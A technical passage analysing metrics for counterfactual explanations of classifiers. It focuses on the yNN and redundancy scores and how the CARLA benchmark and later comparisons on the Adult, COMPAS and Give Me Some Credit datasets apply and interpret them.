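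The average also leaves out people for whom the method found no counterfactual that changed the prediction. In Redelmeier and colleagues' comparison on the Adult census data, AR-LIME, which searches a linear approximation of the model around each person, returned 554 counterfactuals for 1,000 people. Only 139 of those counterfactuals changed the prediction, so by the formula, AR-LIME's yNN of 0.69 is an average over those 139 people alone.

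### What the neighbour count leaves out

The yNN score checks a counterfactual and its neighbours, but not the points between them. Suppose a lender's model accepts incomes above £50,000 and, through an accident of training, also accepts incomes between £38,000 and £42,000. The data contain rejected applicants with incomes up to £20,000 and five accepted applicants with incomes from £51,000 to £55,000. For a counterfactual with an income of £40,000, the five nearest data points are the accepted applicants, so its yNN is 1, the maximum. But any path from the counterfactual to those applicants must cross the incomes between £42,000 and £50,000, which the model rejects, so the counterfactual is unjustified.

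A justified counterfactual can also have a low yNN. If the model accepts everyone above £50,000, a counterfactual at £50,100 is justified, because the prediction stays favourable from there up to the accepted applicants. But if five rejected applicants earn between £46,000 and £49,500 and nobody accepted earns less than £60,000, its yNN is 0. Every counterfactual for a logistic regression is justified, but Pawelczyk and colleagues measured a yNN of only 0.16 for one method with such a model on real data.

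The two tests agree more often where data are dense. If five favourable neighbours lie very close to a counterfactual, a pocket that contains the counterfactual but none of those neighbours would have to be tiny.

Using predictions instead of true labels is a separate weakness of yNN. The path test lets only correctly classified training points justify a counterfactual, whereas yNN counts a neighbour as favourable whenever the model predicts the favourable class. If a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours are customers whom the model approved but who all defaulted, its yNN is 1, even though the data suggest that the model is wrong about people like this. On the Adult dataset, Pawelczyk and colleagues' models were 83 and 84 per cent accurate, so about one prediction in six was wrong. If those errors cluster near the decision boundary, where many counterfactuals lie, the predictions for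 their neighbours are wrong more often than that.

yNN counts the model's predictions for a counterfactual's neighbours, which is appropriate if an applicant only wants to know whether the lender accepts people like her counterfactual. Finding out whether the model has good reason to accept them requires their true labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues' phrase "data support" suggests that yNN checks for good reason, but it can't do so using predictions alone.

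yNN takes less computation than the path test. It needs one neighbour search and at most five predictions for each counterfactual, whereas the path test compares large numbers of sampled points with one another. Laugel and colleagues designed the path test for data with few features. The number of points needed to fill a region evenly grows exponentially with the number of features, so the 20 inputs of the Adult dataset would already be a problem.

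### Choices that change the score

With $k = 5$, a single counterfactual can score only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Changing $k$ can change its score a great deal. Suppose its ten nearest neighbours, in order of distance, are two favourable points, three unfavourable and five favourable. The score is 1 for $k = 1$, 0.67 for $k = 3$, 0.4 for $k = 5$ and 0.7 for $k = 10$. If $k$ covers the whole dataset, every counterfactual gets the same score, the overall share of favourable predictions.

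Pawelczyk and colleagues say that five neighbours ensure enough data support, but they do not test other values. With $k$ fixed at five, the score also describes a smaller region in a larger dataset, other things being equal, because the neighbours are closer. Five people are 0.05 per cent of the 10,000 defendants in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, and about 0.003 per cent of the 150,000 borrowers in Give Me Some Credit.

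The scaling of the features determines which data points count as neighbours, just as it determined which of the loan applicant's two counterfactuals was closer to her original data. For yNN, Redelmeier and colleagues use Euclidean distance on normalised data, which avoids the worst effects of mismatched units. If the data were scaled by range, extreme values could still distort the score, because one enormous loan would shrink the differences between all the other loans towards zero.

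Categorical features make the choice of distance harder because there is no natural scale for how far "married" is from "single". If a category takes the values 0 and 1, a mismatch counts as much as the full range of a scaled numerical feature. Euclidean distance gives mismatches more relative weight because it squares the differences. A numerical difference of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the squared distance, so it takes twelve such differences to outweigh one mismatch, compared with four under Gower distance, which averages the scaled differences without squaring them. With Euclidean distance, the nearest neighbours therefore tend to be people in the same categories as the counterfactual, even if their ages and incomes differ considerably.

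The encoding also affects the distance. If "married" and "single" each have their own column, a mismatch adds 2 to the squared distance instead of 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues had to use both encodings because some of the methods they compared required separate columns and others required a single one.

The score also depends on which data the search covers. Redelmeier and colleagues searched the whole dataset, including the people whose predictions they were explaining, so a factual can be a neighbour of its own counterfactual. The factual's prediction is unfavourable by definition, so if it is one of the five nearest points, the score cannot exceed 0.8. This is most likely to happen with methods that make very small changes. Searching only training data that exclude the factuals would prevent it, although similar rejected people might still be among the five nearest points.

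A related problem arises when the counterfactual is itself a data point. FACE, one of the methods in CARLA, searches for a path through dense regions of the data and returns a real person's record from the dataset. The published yNN formula does not exclude that record from its own neighbours. Standard search software does not exclude it automatically either. In scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* routines, a search from a stored point normally returns that point, at distance zero.

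Counting the record as its own neighbour guarantees a successful FACE counterfactual a score of at least 0.2. The record replaces the fifth-nearest other person, so the score rises by 0.2 if that person's prediction is unfavourable and stays the same otherwise. For example, if only the third of the five nearest other people has a favourable prediction, the score is 0.2 without the record and 0.4 with it. Methods that generate new points don't benefit from this, so a fair comparison should exclude exact matches. FACE had another advantage in Pawelczyk and colleagues' benchmark because they chose the search radius for one version of it partly for the high yNN it gave.

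### Neighbours that are far away

Every counterfactual has five nearest data points, however remote they are, and yNN gives a neighbour on the far side of the dataset the same weight as a near-identical one. Consider a model that accepts anyone with savings above 50,000 dollars. The data contain ten people:

- One person has 47,000 dollars and an unfavourable prediction.
- Four people have 51,000, 52,000, 53,000 and 54,000 dollars, and favourable predictions.
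- Five people have 96,000, 97,000, 98,000, 99,000 and 100,000 dollars, and favourable predictions.

yNN can score an unrealistic counterfactual above a more realistic one. One method produces a counterfactual in which an applicant saves 500,000 dollars, and another produces one in which she saves 51,500. The five nearest neighbours of the first are the five richest people in the data. All five have the favourable outcome, so its yNN is 1, although nobody in the data has even a quarter of that sum. The second is close to real people, but one of its five nearest neighbours was rejected, so its yNN is 0.8.

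Two other measures put them in the right order:

| Measure | 500,000 dollars | 51,500 dollars | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| yNN, five neighbours | 1.0 | 0.8 | higher |
| Average distance to the five nearest people | 402,000 dollars | 1,900 dollars | lower |
| Local outlier factor, two neighbours | 267 | 1 | near 1 |

The feasibility score averages the distances from the counterfactual to its $k$ nearest data points, as Kinjo's plausibility score does, but it also divides each distance by the number of features. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Redelmeier and colleagues adapted the score from earlier work that used only the single nearest point, and they set $k$ to 5 to match yNN. They consider feasibility an important check on methods that treat features as independent, because such methods can return counterfactuals completely outside the range of the data.

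A raw average distance has a weakness of its own, which is that some real people live in sparse regions. A gap of 10,000 dollars may be large among people with modest savings and perfectly ordinary among millionaires. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* gives the full definition. Let $d_k(x_i)$ be the distance from a data point $x_i$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from $x'$ to $x_i$ is the actual distance between them or $d_k(x_i)$, whichever is larger, which keeps tiny gaps from producing enormous densities. The local density $\mathrm{lrd}_k(x')$ is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from $x'$ to its $k$ neighbours, and

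$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x')} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x_i)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x')},$$

where $N_k(x')$ is the set of those neighbours. A value near 1 means that the counterfactual's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings. A much larger value marks an outlier.

In the savings example with $k = 2$, the neighbours of the 500,000-dollar counterfactual have 100,000 and 99,000 dollars. Its average reachability distance is 400,500 dollars, while the average for each neighbour is 1,500, so the factor is 400,500 / 1,500 = 267. For the 51,500-dollar counterfactual, all the averages are 1,500, so the factor is 1.

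Readers have to check whether a high LOF is good or bad in a given paper. The paper on tree-based ensembles uses a software version that returns +1 for ordinary points and −1 for outliers, so a high "LOF" there means a realistic counterfactual.

Feasibility and the local outlier factor are calculated without the model's predictions, so neither can replace yNN. A counterfactual closely surrounded by rejected applicants would score well on both. In Redelmeier and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset, CRUDS, a method that generates counterfactuals with a neural network, had a perfect yNN of 1.00 but the worst feasibility score of all the methods, 0.49. It turned one 39-year-old with 13 years of education into an 80-year-old with 21 years of education who works 75 hours a week. C-CHVAE, which also uses a neural network, had the best feasibility score, 0.05, but the worst yNN, 0.02. Its counterfactuals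 were close to real people, but the model gave nearly all of those people the unfavourable prediction.

An obvious remedy is to measure the distance to favourable people only. An overview of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes that researchers sometimes restrict outlier tests to data from the counterfactual's target class. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, a workshop paper, proposed a measure of this type called proximity. It starts from $a_0$, the nearest training point that belongs to the counterfactual's class and that the model classifies correctly:

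$$P(x') = \frac{\|x' - a_0\|}{\min_i \|a_0 - x_i\|}.$$

The denominator is the distance from $a_0$ to its nearest neighbour among the correctly classified points of that class. A value around 1 or below means the counterfactual is about as close to real data as real data points are to one another. In the savings example, if the model's predictions are all correct, the 500,000-dollar counterfactual scores 400 and the 51,500-dollar one scores 0.5.

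The workshop paper reports scores for the iris dataset. For one flower, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and the one from HCLS scored 12.98. Across the test set, 86.7 per cent of the HCLS counterfactuals scored between 0 and 3, and the rest scored about 14. HCLS did slightly better than Growing Spheres on the path test, but favouring confident predictions can evidently put its counterfactuals far from the data.

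Proximity comes closer than yNN to the original concern because it uses both distance and true labels. It still does not test for a path, and the workshop paper treats connectedness as a separate requirement. In another iris experiment, with a classifier chosen to produce isolated regions, 17.8 per cent of the counterfactuals had no connection to the training data. Proximity is also fragile because it relies on a single training point. If the nearest approved customer is 90,000 dollars from anyone similar, a counterfactual 80,000 dollars away from her gets an acceptable score of 0.89.

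## What the two scores showed in the 2021 CARLA comparison

Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced the two scores alongside a comparison of eleven existing methods. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units on each of the Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit datasets. The favourable prediction is a high income on Adult, no high risk score for reoffending on COMPAS, and no financial distress within two years on Give Me Some Credit. Each method had to find a counterfactual for every person with an unfavourable prediction.

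Six of the methods are independence-based, which means that they treat each feature as if it could change without affecting the others:

- AR uses integer programming, an exact search over discrete options, to find the cheapest set of allowed changes that takes a linear model past its threshold. AR-LIME applies the same search to a linear approximation of a more complex model.
- Wachter, CEM and DiCE follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the model's score fastest. They differ mainly in what they penalise, and DiCE can also return several varied counterfactuals, though here it returned one per person.
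- Growing Spheres samples random points further and further from the factual.

The other five are dependence-based, which means that they use the data to take account of how features vary together:

- FACE-EPS and FACE-KNN link similar people in the data and follow the shortest path to someone with a favourable prediction. FACE-EPS links people within a fixed distance of each other, and FACE-KNN links each person to the 50 nearest.
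- CLUE and REVISE use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a person's data into a short code and rebuilds the data from it. They search for a suitable code instead of changing the features directly.
- CEM-VAE is CEM with an extra penalty, based on an autoencoder, that should make the counterfactuals more realistic.

These are the results for the neural network on two of the datasets, with the dependence-based methods in the last five rows:

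| Method | Adult: yNN | Redundancy | Success | Give Me Some Credit: yNN | Redundancy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.62 | 0.00 | 28% | 0.89 | 0.00 | 7% |
| CEM | 0.26 | 3.96 | 100% | 0.95 | 5.46 | 100% |
| DiCE | 0.71 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 0.30 | 3.77 | 100% | 0.40 | 6.64 | 100% |
| Wachter | 0.23 | 4.45 | 50% | 0.58 | 6.56 | 100% |
| CEM-VAE | 0.12 | 9.68 | 100% | 1.00 | 8.40 | 100% |
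| CLUE | 0.82 | 8.05 | 100% | 1.00 | 9.39 | 93% |
| FACE-EPS | 0.65 | 5.19 | 99% | 0.99 | 8.06 | 100% |
| FACE-KNN | 0.60 | 5.11 | 100% | 0.98 | 9.00 | 100% |
| REVISE | 0.20 | 8.65 | 100% | 1.00 | 9.50 | 100% |

### How well the published conclusions fit the table

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that no independence-based method beat all the others, but that AR, AR-LIME and DiCE changed the fewest features and therefore had the lowest redundancy. The results for Adult and Give Me Some Credit agree with this for both models. On COMPAS with logistic regression, however, Growing Spheres had lower redundancy than DiCE (0.64 against 0.94), and AR produced no successful counterfactuals.

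The dependence-based methods had far more redundancy than the independence-based ones, although the 2021 CARLA paper treats redundancy as particularly important for independence-based methods. On Adult with the neural network, average redundancy was 7.3 for the dependence-based methods and 2.5 for the independence-based ones.

The CARLA researchers also name FACE-EPS as the strongest dependence-based method on yNN. It has the highest average in the group over the two main datasets and both models, about 0.82, followed by CLUE at 0.79. But across all three datasets and both models, it came first in only one of six comparisons, beating REVISE 0.64 to 0.62 on Adult with logistic regression. Its advantage is consistency, since it never scored below 0.64, while CLUE fell to 0.33 and REVISE to 0.20. Some of that consistency may come from its search radius, which the researchers tuned partly for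 yNN, and from returned records that count as their own neighbours.

The CARLA paper's last conclusion about yNN is that dependence-based methods score higher on average, which it presents as a sign that they produce fewer outliers. Their average is higher, but on Adult with the neural network the difference is only 0.48 to 0.42, and it depends entirely on CLUE, without which the dependence-based average would be 0.39. The two lowest scores, REVISE's 0.20 and CEM-VAE's 0.12, also belong to this group. Even a clear difference in yNN would be weak evidence about outliers, because the score ignores how far away the neighbours are.

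The two scores also don't measure whether a counterfactual changes a person's age, sex or race, which the benchmark held fixed. CLUE had a yNN of 0.82 on Adult, but its counterfactuals broke these constraints 1.28 times on average. Such a counterfactual may have many neighbours with the favourable outcome, but a person can't reach it if she would have to become younger or change her race. DiCE had a slightly lower yNN, 0.71, and broke the constraints only 0.17 times on average.

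### Scores rise with the share of favourable cases

The three datasets differ greatly in how many people have the favourable outcome. Averaging the published yNN scores within each group gives the following:

| Dataset and model | People with the favourable outcome | Average yNN, independence-based | Average yNN, dependence-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 24% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
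| COMPAS, neural network | 65% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 65% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Give Me Some Credit, neural network | 93% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 93% | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The average for independence-based methods on COMPAS with logistic regression leaves out AR, which had no successes to score.

Almost everyone in Give Me Some Credit has the favourable outcome, so a counterfactual could land nearly anywhere in the data and have favourable neighbours. This may explain why the dependence-based methods score twice as high on yNN there as on Adult. If a counterfactual's neighbours were a random sample of the dataset, its expected yNN would be $p$, the share of people in the dataset whom the model classifies favourably.

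Benchmarks could therefore publish $p$ next to yNN and report the difference:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{yNN} - p.$$

If we take the share of favourable outcomes as a rough value for $p$, DiCE's yNN of 0.71 on Adult is 0.47 above $p$, while its 0.90 on Give Me Some Credit is 0.03 below, so the lower raw score is the more impressive one. Because yNN cannot exceed 1, the largest possible gain over $p$ is 0.76 on Adult but only 0.07 on Give Me Some Credit, which leaves little room to tell good methods apart on the second dataset.

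The paper gives the share of people with the favourable outcome but not the share with a favourable prediction. The models' accuracy limits how far apart the two can be. A model that wrongly approves some people and wrongly rejects others changes the total by the difference between these errors, which cannot exceed all its errors together. If $b$ is the share with the favourable outcome, then

$$|p - b| \le 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

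The neural network's accuracy is 0.84 on Adult and 0.93 on Give Me Some Credit. If those figures hold across each full dataset, $p$ is between 0.08 and 0.40 on Adult and between 0.86 and 1.00 on Give Me Some Credit. On Adult, CLUE, DiCE, AR-LIME and both versions of FACE score above 0.40, so their counterfactuals have more favourable neighbours than random sampling would give. The other five methods score 0.30 or less, and CEM-VAE's 0.12 could even be below $p$. On Give Me Some Credit, the dependence-based methods score 0.98 to 1.00, which may be no higher than $p$.

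The network's accuracy of 0.93 on Give Me Some Credit is no better than it would get by approving everyone, since 93 per cent of the borrowers have the favourable outcome. The fact that it approves a counterfactual's neighbours is therefore weak evidence that they are good borrowers.

Class balance doesn't explain Growing Spheres' yNN of 0.40 on Give Me Some Credit, which is far below any possible $p$. The method's search begins at a rejected applicant and stops soon after the prediction changes, so many of the people nearest its counterfactuals are probably other rejected applicants. In a mostly favourable dataset, therefore, only a low score is informative.

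A stricter comparison would use a crude baseline that gives every rejected person the data of a randomly chosen approved person. Approved people tend to have approved neighbours, so this baseline would usually have a yNN above $p$. A method with a lower yNN than the baseline would need some other advantage, such as smaller changes.

Class balance can also differ between versions of the same dataset. Furman and colleagues use a version of Give Me Some Credit with 16,714 people, half of whom have the favourable outcome. A yNN of 0.90 would probably be well above $p$ on that version, but it may be below $p$ on the original.

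### Averages over the successes alone

On Give Me Some Credit, AR-LIME changed the prediction for only 7 per cent of the people it was supposed to help, yet its scores were excellent, with a redundancy of 0.00 and a yNN of 0.89, almost the same as DiCE's 0.90. The yNN score covers only the successful counterfactuals. Redundancy apparently does too, because the paper leaves it blank for AR on COMPAS, where no counterfactual succeeded. In a library that builds on CARLA, CHARM Lab warns users that the software replaces failed counterfactuals with missing values.

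The people for whom a weak method succeeds are unlikely to be typical. An applicant just below the threshold may need only one change, which guarantees a redundancy of zero, while one far below it may need several, which gives a method more chances to include an unnecessary one. If AR-LIME succeeds mostly with applicants near the threshold, its redundancy is low partly because it fails on the harder cases.

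DiCE succeeded for everyone and had an average redundancy of 0.58. It could have had zero redundancy for the 7 per cent whom AR-LIME also helped and an average of 0.62 for the other 93 per cent. The two methods would then have the same redundancy for the people they both helped, despite their published scores of 0.00 and 0.58. Checking this would require comparing them on the same people.

One can also count each failure as zero when computing yNN, because a failed counterfactual gives a person no route to the favourable outcome. This multiplies the score by the success rate. AR-LIME's yNN on Give Me Some Credit then falls from 0.89 to 0.06, while DiCE's stays at 0.90. On Adult, AR-LIME's falls from 0.62 to 0.17. This would not work for redundancy, where zero is the best possible score.

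*FCx* (2026), which presents another counterfactual method, makes the related argument that sparse counterfactuals are not much use unless they also succeed and are feasible. Although CEM had the best sparsity on all four datasets in the paper, *FCx* therefore gives this little weight.

AR's failures are surprising because it has direct access to a logistic regression's weights. It succeeded for only 52 per cent of people on Adult, 39 per cent on Give Me Some Credit and none on COMPAS. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the smallest change AR suggested often failed to change the prediction, so they generated 150 suggestions per person and searched for one that worked. They do not explain why this search still failed for so many people.

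The fault could lie in the method, in the limits on which features it may change, or in the software. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recourse Bench* that CARLA had no systematic way to check whether its versions of the methods reproduced the published results. CHARM Lab gives AR and the other methods from the 2021 comparison its lowest reproducibility rating, meaning that an implementation exists but has no script to reproduce the original results.

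### The same method with a different model

Replacing the neural network with logistic regression changes some yNN scores on Adult dramatically and leaves others almost the same:

| Method | yNN, neural network | yNN, logistic regression | Redundancy, neural network | Redundancy, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.20 | 0.62 | 8.65 | 7.92 |
| CLUE | 0.82 | 0.33 | 8.05 | 7.30 |
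| CEM-VAE | 0.12 | 0.43 | 9.68 | 10.05 |
| FACE-EPS | 0.65 | 0.64 | 5.19 | 5.11 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.77 | 3.94 |

CLUE has the highest yNN of the ten methods with the neural network but only the seventh highest with logistic regression. REVISE ranks ninth with the neural network and third with logistic regression. Someone choosing between them by yNN would pick CLUE for the neural network and REVISE for logistic regression, although the two models are almost equally accurate.

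A new model can affect yNN in three ways. It rejects a somewhat different set of people, so the method starts from different factuals. Its decision boundary is in a different place, so the search ends at different counterfactuals. And it may classify the neighbours differently, which would change the score even if the counterfactual stayed the same. The published averages can't separate these effects. FACE may be less sensitive to the shift in the boundary because it can only return people who are already in the data, whereas REVISE and CLUE use the model's gradient and an autoencoder to generate new points.

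Redundancy is steadier for these five methods, but not for every method. Wachter's redundancy on Adult is 4.45 with the neural network and 1.67 with logistic regression. Its success rate also rises from 50 to 100 per cent, so the two averages describe different groups of people as well as different models.

Ahmed and colleagues, using their own software, also found that Wachter's method succeeded less often with a neural network than with a linear model. On COMPAS, its success rate fell from 100 to 74 per cent, similar to the fall from 100 to 66 per cent in the CARLA comparison. The rate for another method, LARR, fell from 100 per cent to zero. Ahmed and colleagues warn against testing new methods only on simple models.

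DiCE and FACE need different encodings of yes-or-no features, so Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a separate version of each type of model for each encoding. Even within one type of model, small differences between methods, such as DiCE's 0.71 against FACE-EPS's 0.65, could therefore come partly from using different versions. They give no ranges for yNN or redundancy and do not test how much the scores vary when the same model is retrained. Furman and colleagues caution more generally that differences between methods may come from the experimental set-up, and note that CARLA does not fix every part of it.

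### Why methods with autoencoders change so much

CLUE and REVISE had redundancies between 7.3 and 9.6 on the two main datasets. Their counterfactuals come out of a decoder, the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds data from a code. If $z$ is the factual's code, $g$ the decoder and $\delta_z$ the change that the search makes to the code, the total change to the person's data is

$$x' - x = \bigl[g(z + \delta_z) - g(z)\bigr] + \bigl[g(z) - x\bigr].$$

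The first bracket is the effect of the search. The second is the reconstruction error, which would be there even if the search changed nothing. This error causes the tiny changes that inflate the redundancy count.

The results fit Pawelczyk and colleagues' suspicion that imprecise reconstruction is the cause. Among the dependence-based methods, CLUE and REVISE had the smallest total changes (L1) but changed the most features (L0), as one would expect from many small errors. On Give Me Some Credit, REVISE changed age, the only feature that had to stay fixed, in 97 per cent of cases with the neural network. The dataset has only 11 features and redundancy was 9.50, so on average at most 1.5 changes per counterfactual could not be undone individually.

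Reconstruction error explains only part of the redundancy. FACE has no decoder, but its two versions scored 8.06 and 9.00 for redundancy on Give Me Some Credit with the neural network. FACE returns another real person's data, and two people rarely have the same age, income and debts. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the redundancy of CLUE and REVISE as up to twice that of FACE, but the largest ratio in their results is about 1.7, on Adult. On COMPAS, REVISE had less redundancy than either version of FACE.

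The code itself also makes sparse changes difficult. In CARLA's tutorial, the autoencoder for Adult compresses each person's 20 features into eight numbers, so changing one number usually changes several features. According to *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022), REVISE searches such codes by following the gradient in small steps, while C-CHVAE samples codes within a radius that it widens until one succeeds. Neither method limits how many features the decoder changes. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) likewise reports that searching among codes does not guarantee sparse changes to the original features.

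On Adult with the neural network, redundancy was 3.96 for CEM and 9.68 for CEM-VAE, which adds an autoencoder penalty. For plain CEM, the researchers gave a weight of 0.9 to the L1 distance, which favours changes to few features. For CEM-VAE, they gave that weight to the autoencoder penalty and do not mention L1. The higher redundancy could therefore come from the autoencoder penalty, a weaker L1 penalty, or both.

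*FASTER-CE* (2022) reduces the number of features changed in a counterfactual produced by an autoencoder. If someone wants a counterfactual that changes only income, the method first finds a suitable code and decodes it. It then sets every feature except income back to its factual value and checks the prediction again. If the prediction is no longer favourable, it tries random adjustments. Unlike the redundancy count, this method checks whether all the other changes can be undone at once, but it can make the counterfactual less realistic.

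## How later benchmarks have read and combined the scores

Researchers who adopted the two scores agree on what redundancy counts but disagree on what yNN measures. Pawelczyk and colleagues call it data support, Redelmeier and colleagues call it closeness to the decision boundary, and *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* calls it plausibility. Rewriting the formula makes all three readings testable.

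### Three readings of one formula

Draw a ball around a counterfactual that is just large enough to hold its $k$ nearest data points. Let $p$ be the share of all data points with a favourable prediction, $Q_1$ the fraction of those favourable points that lie inside the ball, and $Q_0$ the same fraction for the unfavourable points. If $m$ of the $k$ neighbours are favourable, the counterfactual's score is

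$$\frac{m}{k} = \frac{p\,Q_1}{p\,Q_1 + (1-p)\,Q_0}.$$

The formula does not include the size of the ball. Data support requires many favourable people in a small ball, but a high score only requires $Q_1$ to be large compared with $Q_0$. The ratio needed for a given score also depends on $p$. If we use each dataset's share of favourable outcomes as a rough value for $p$, a score of 0.5 on Adult means that a favourable person is about three times as likely as an unfavourable one to lie inside the ball. On Give Me Some Credit, the score would still be 0.5 if an unfavourable person were 13 times as likely as a favourable one to lie there.

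The boundary reading works best when the data points are evenly spread. Suppose there is a single feature and the counterfactual lies a distance $t$ past the boundary. If the ball has radius $r$, the favourable side takes up $r + t$ of its total width of $2r$, so the score is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{t}{r}\right) \;\text{ for } t \le r, \qquad 1 \;\text{ for } t > r.$$

The score is one half at the boundary and rises with distance from it until the ball no longer reaches the other side. Even in this ideal case, the score measures distance relative to the local spacing of the data.

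With evenly spread data and a flat boundary, successful counterfactuals should have an average yNN of at least 0.5. In Redelmeier and colleagues' results on Adult, CEM averaged 0.27, Growing Spheres 0.33 and Wachter's method 0.19. Either people with unfavourable predictions are more common around these counterfactuals, or the boundary curves around small favourable regions.

When data are unevenly distributed, a counterfactual's yNN score can be unrelated to its distance from the decision boundary. If a model accepts incomes above £50,000 but no rejected applicant earns more than £20,000, a counterfactual at £50,100 is almost on the boundary but can have five accepted neighbours, for a score of 1. If instead five rejected applicants earn just under £50,000 and no accepted applicant earns less than £120,000, a counterfactual at £70,000 is well past the boundary but scores 0.

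The formula supports the plausibility reading least. The ONB-MACF paper defines a plausible counterfactual as one that follows the data distribution and is not an outlier. yNN does not measure this because its formula leaves out the size of the ball. In the paper's results on a dataset of Portuguese white wines, CRUDS had a perfect yNN of 1, although its counterfactuals were an average squared distance of 0.467 from the original wines. NICE, which copies feature values from a real example of the other class, had a yNN of 0.524. Its average squared distance was 0.023, so its counterfactuals were very close to at least one real wine, the one they started from.

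The paper examines each of NICE's 200 wine counterfactuals. It calls 83 of them borderline because two or three of their five neighbours belonged to the original class. It compares another 49, which had four or five such neighbours, to adversarial examples. It concludes that NICE's counterfactuals are often too close to the boundary, so here it uses yNN in the same sense as Redelmeier and colleagues.

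Data support is the best of the three readings, provided that the neighbours are close. A benchmark could show whether they are by reporting yNN together with the distance to the fifth neighbour.

### A ranking that puts redundancy last

Redelmeier and colleagues rank success and distance highest because the original definition of a counterfactual is based on them. They consider leaving fixed features unchanged vital for anyone who wants recourse, and the feasibility score important as a check on realism. They value yNN less and rank redundancy last because it does not account for dependence between features.

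Their own method, MCCE, follows these priorities. It learns how changeable features are distributed given fixed ones, such as age and sex, then generates 50,000 artificial people with the applicant's fixed features. It discards those with an unfavourable prediction, keeps those who differ from the applicant in the fewest features, and returns the closest of them. A baseline applies the same selection to real people in the data.

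They compared the methods on 1,000 people from each of two datasets, using neural networks of the same shape as in the 2021 CARLA comparison. They ruled out every method that sometimes failed to change the prediction or that often changed fixed features. These are the results for the rest:

| Method | Adult: features changed | Redundancy | yNN | Give Me Some Credit: features changed | Redundancy | yNN |
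|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCCE | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.39 | 3.96 | 2.88 | 0.92 |
| Baseline | 3.42 | 1.94 | 0.68 | 4.61 | 3.71 | 0.97 |
| DiCE | 1.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| CEM | 4.94 | 3.94 | 0.27 | 6.42 | 5.41 | 0.94 |
| CEM-VAE | 4.94 | 3.94 | 0.27 | 6.41 | 5.41 | 0.94 |
| Growing Spheres | 5.50 | 3.84 | 0.33 | 9.00 | 6.59 | 0.41 |

On the Adult dataset, DiCE had the best redundancy and yNN scores, but Redelmeier and colleagues did not prefer it because it sometimes changed fixed features and its counterfactuals were far from the data. Its feasibility score, where lower is better, was 0.47, compared with 0.18 for MCCE. For one borrower in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, DiCE proposed a debt ratio in the thousands.

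They conclude that MCCE beats the baseline and CEM-VAE on everything except L1 distance. Their table supports this for the number of features changed and for redundancy, but the baseline has better yNN and feasibility scores on both datasets. The baseline returns real records that can count as their own neighbours, so part of its yNN advantage may be artificial. This can add at most 0.2 to its score, which is less than the 0.29 gap on Adult.

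Several results differ sharply from those of 2021. CEM-VAE's redundancy on Adult was 9.68 in the original comparison but is 3.94 here, the same as plain CEM's. The ONB-MACF paper, which also used CARLA's software, found 3.96 for both. The autoencoder penalty seems to have had almost no effect in the two later studies, perhaps because the settings differed, so the high 2021 figure may not be typical of CEM-VAE.

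REVISE's yNN on Adult rose from 0.20 to 0.59. According to Redelmeier and colleagues, the 2021 results came from only 100 people, although Pawelczyk and colleagues describe using everyone with an unfavourable prediction. Even with 100 people, the standard error of an average yNN is at most 0.05, so random sampling is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.39.

Some of the redundancy figures are impossible by definition because they exceed the number of features changed. On Adult, CRUDS changed an average of 8.92 features but had a redundancy of 11.84, and CLUE and REVISE had the same problem. The software may ignore tiny differences when it counts changed features but include them in redundancy. The ONB-MACF paper reports a larger discrepancy on the Titanic passenger dataset, where CLUE changed 8 features and had a redundancy of 22.267. That dataset has several one-hot encoded categories,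 so the redundancy count probably treated each encoded column as a separate feature.

Redelmeier and colleagues also suggest ranking candidate counterfactuals by a weighted sum of Gower distance, number of changes, feasibility, yNN and redundancy, and keeping those with the largest sum. Higher is better only for yNN, so the other four measures need negative weights. If all the weights were positive, the rule would favour distant counterfactuals with many unnecessary changes. All five measures also need a common scale, or redundancy, which can exceed 10, will outweigh yNN, which is at most 1.

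### Eight metrics in one average

The ONB-MACF paper puts its metrics on a common scale and averages them. It compares eleven methods on eight datasets, using 200 factuals from each and a neural network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The datasets are Adult, COMPAS, Give Me Some Credit, the wines, the Titanic, HELOC (American home-equity loans), Irish (Irish schoolchildren) and Saheart (heart disease in South Africa).

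The published averages match a simple rule. For yNN and the success rate, the rule divides each method's value $v$ by the highest value that any method reached on that dataset. For the other six metrics, where lower is better, the rescaled value is

$$1 - \frac{v}{v_{\max}}.$$

The paper averages each metric over the datasets and then takes the mean of all eight metrics.

Five of the eight measures reward small or few changes: L0, L1, squared Euclidean distance (L2), the largest single change (L∞) and redundancy. The other three are yNN, success and respect for fixed features. Together, the first five therefore have five times the weight of yNN in a method's overall mean. NICE has a rescaled redundancy of 0.939 and a yNN of 0.561, while CRUDS has 0.045 and 0.886. Their overall means are 0.808 and 0.353, and the first five measures account for 0.40 of the roughly 0.45 gap.

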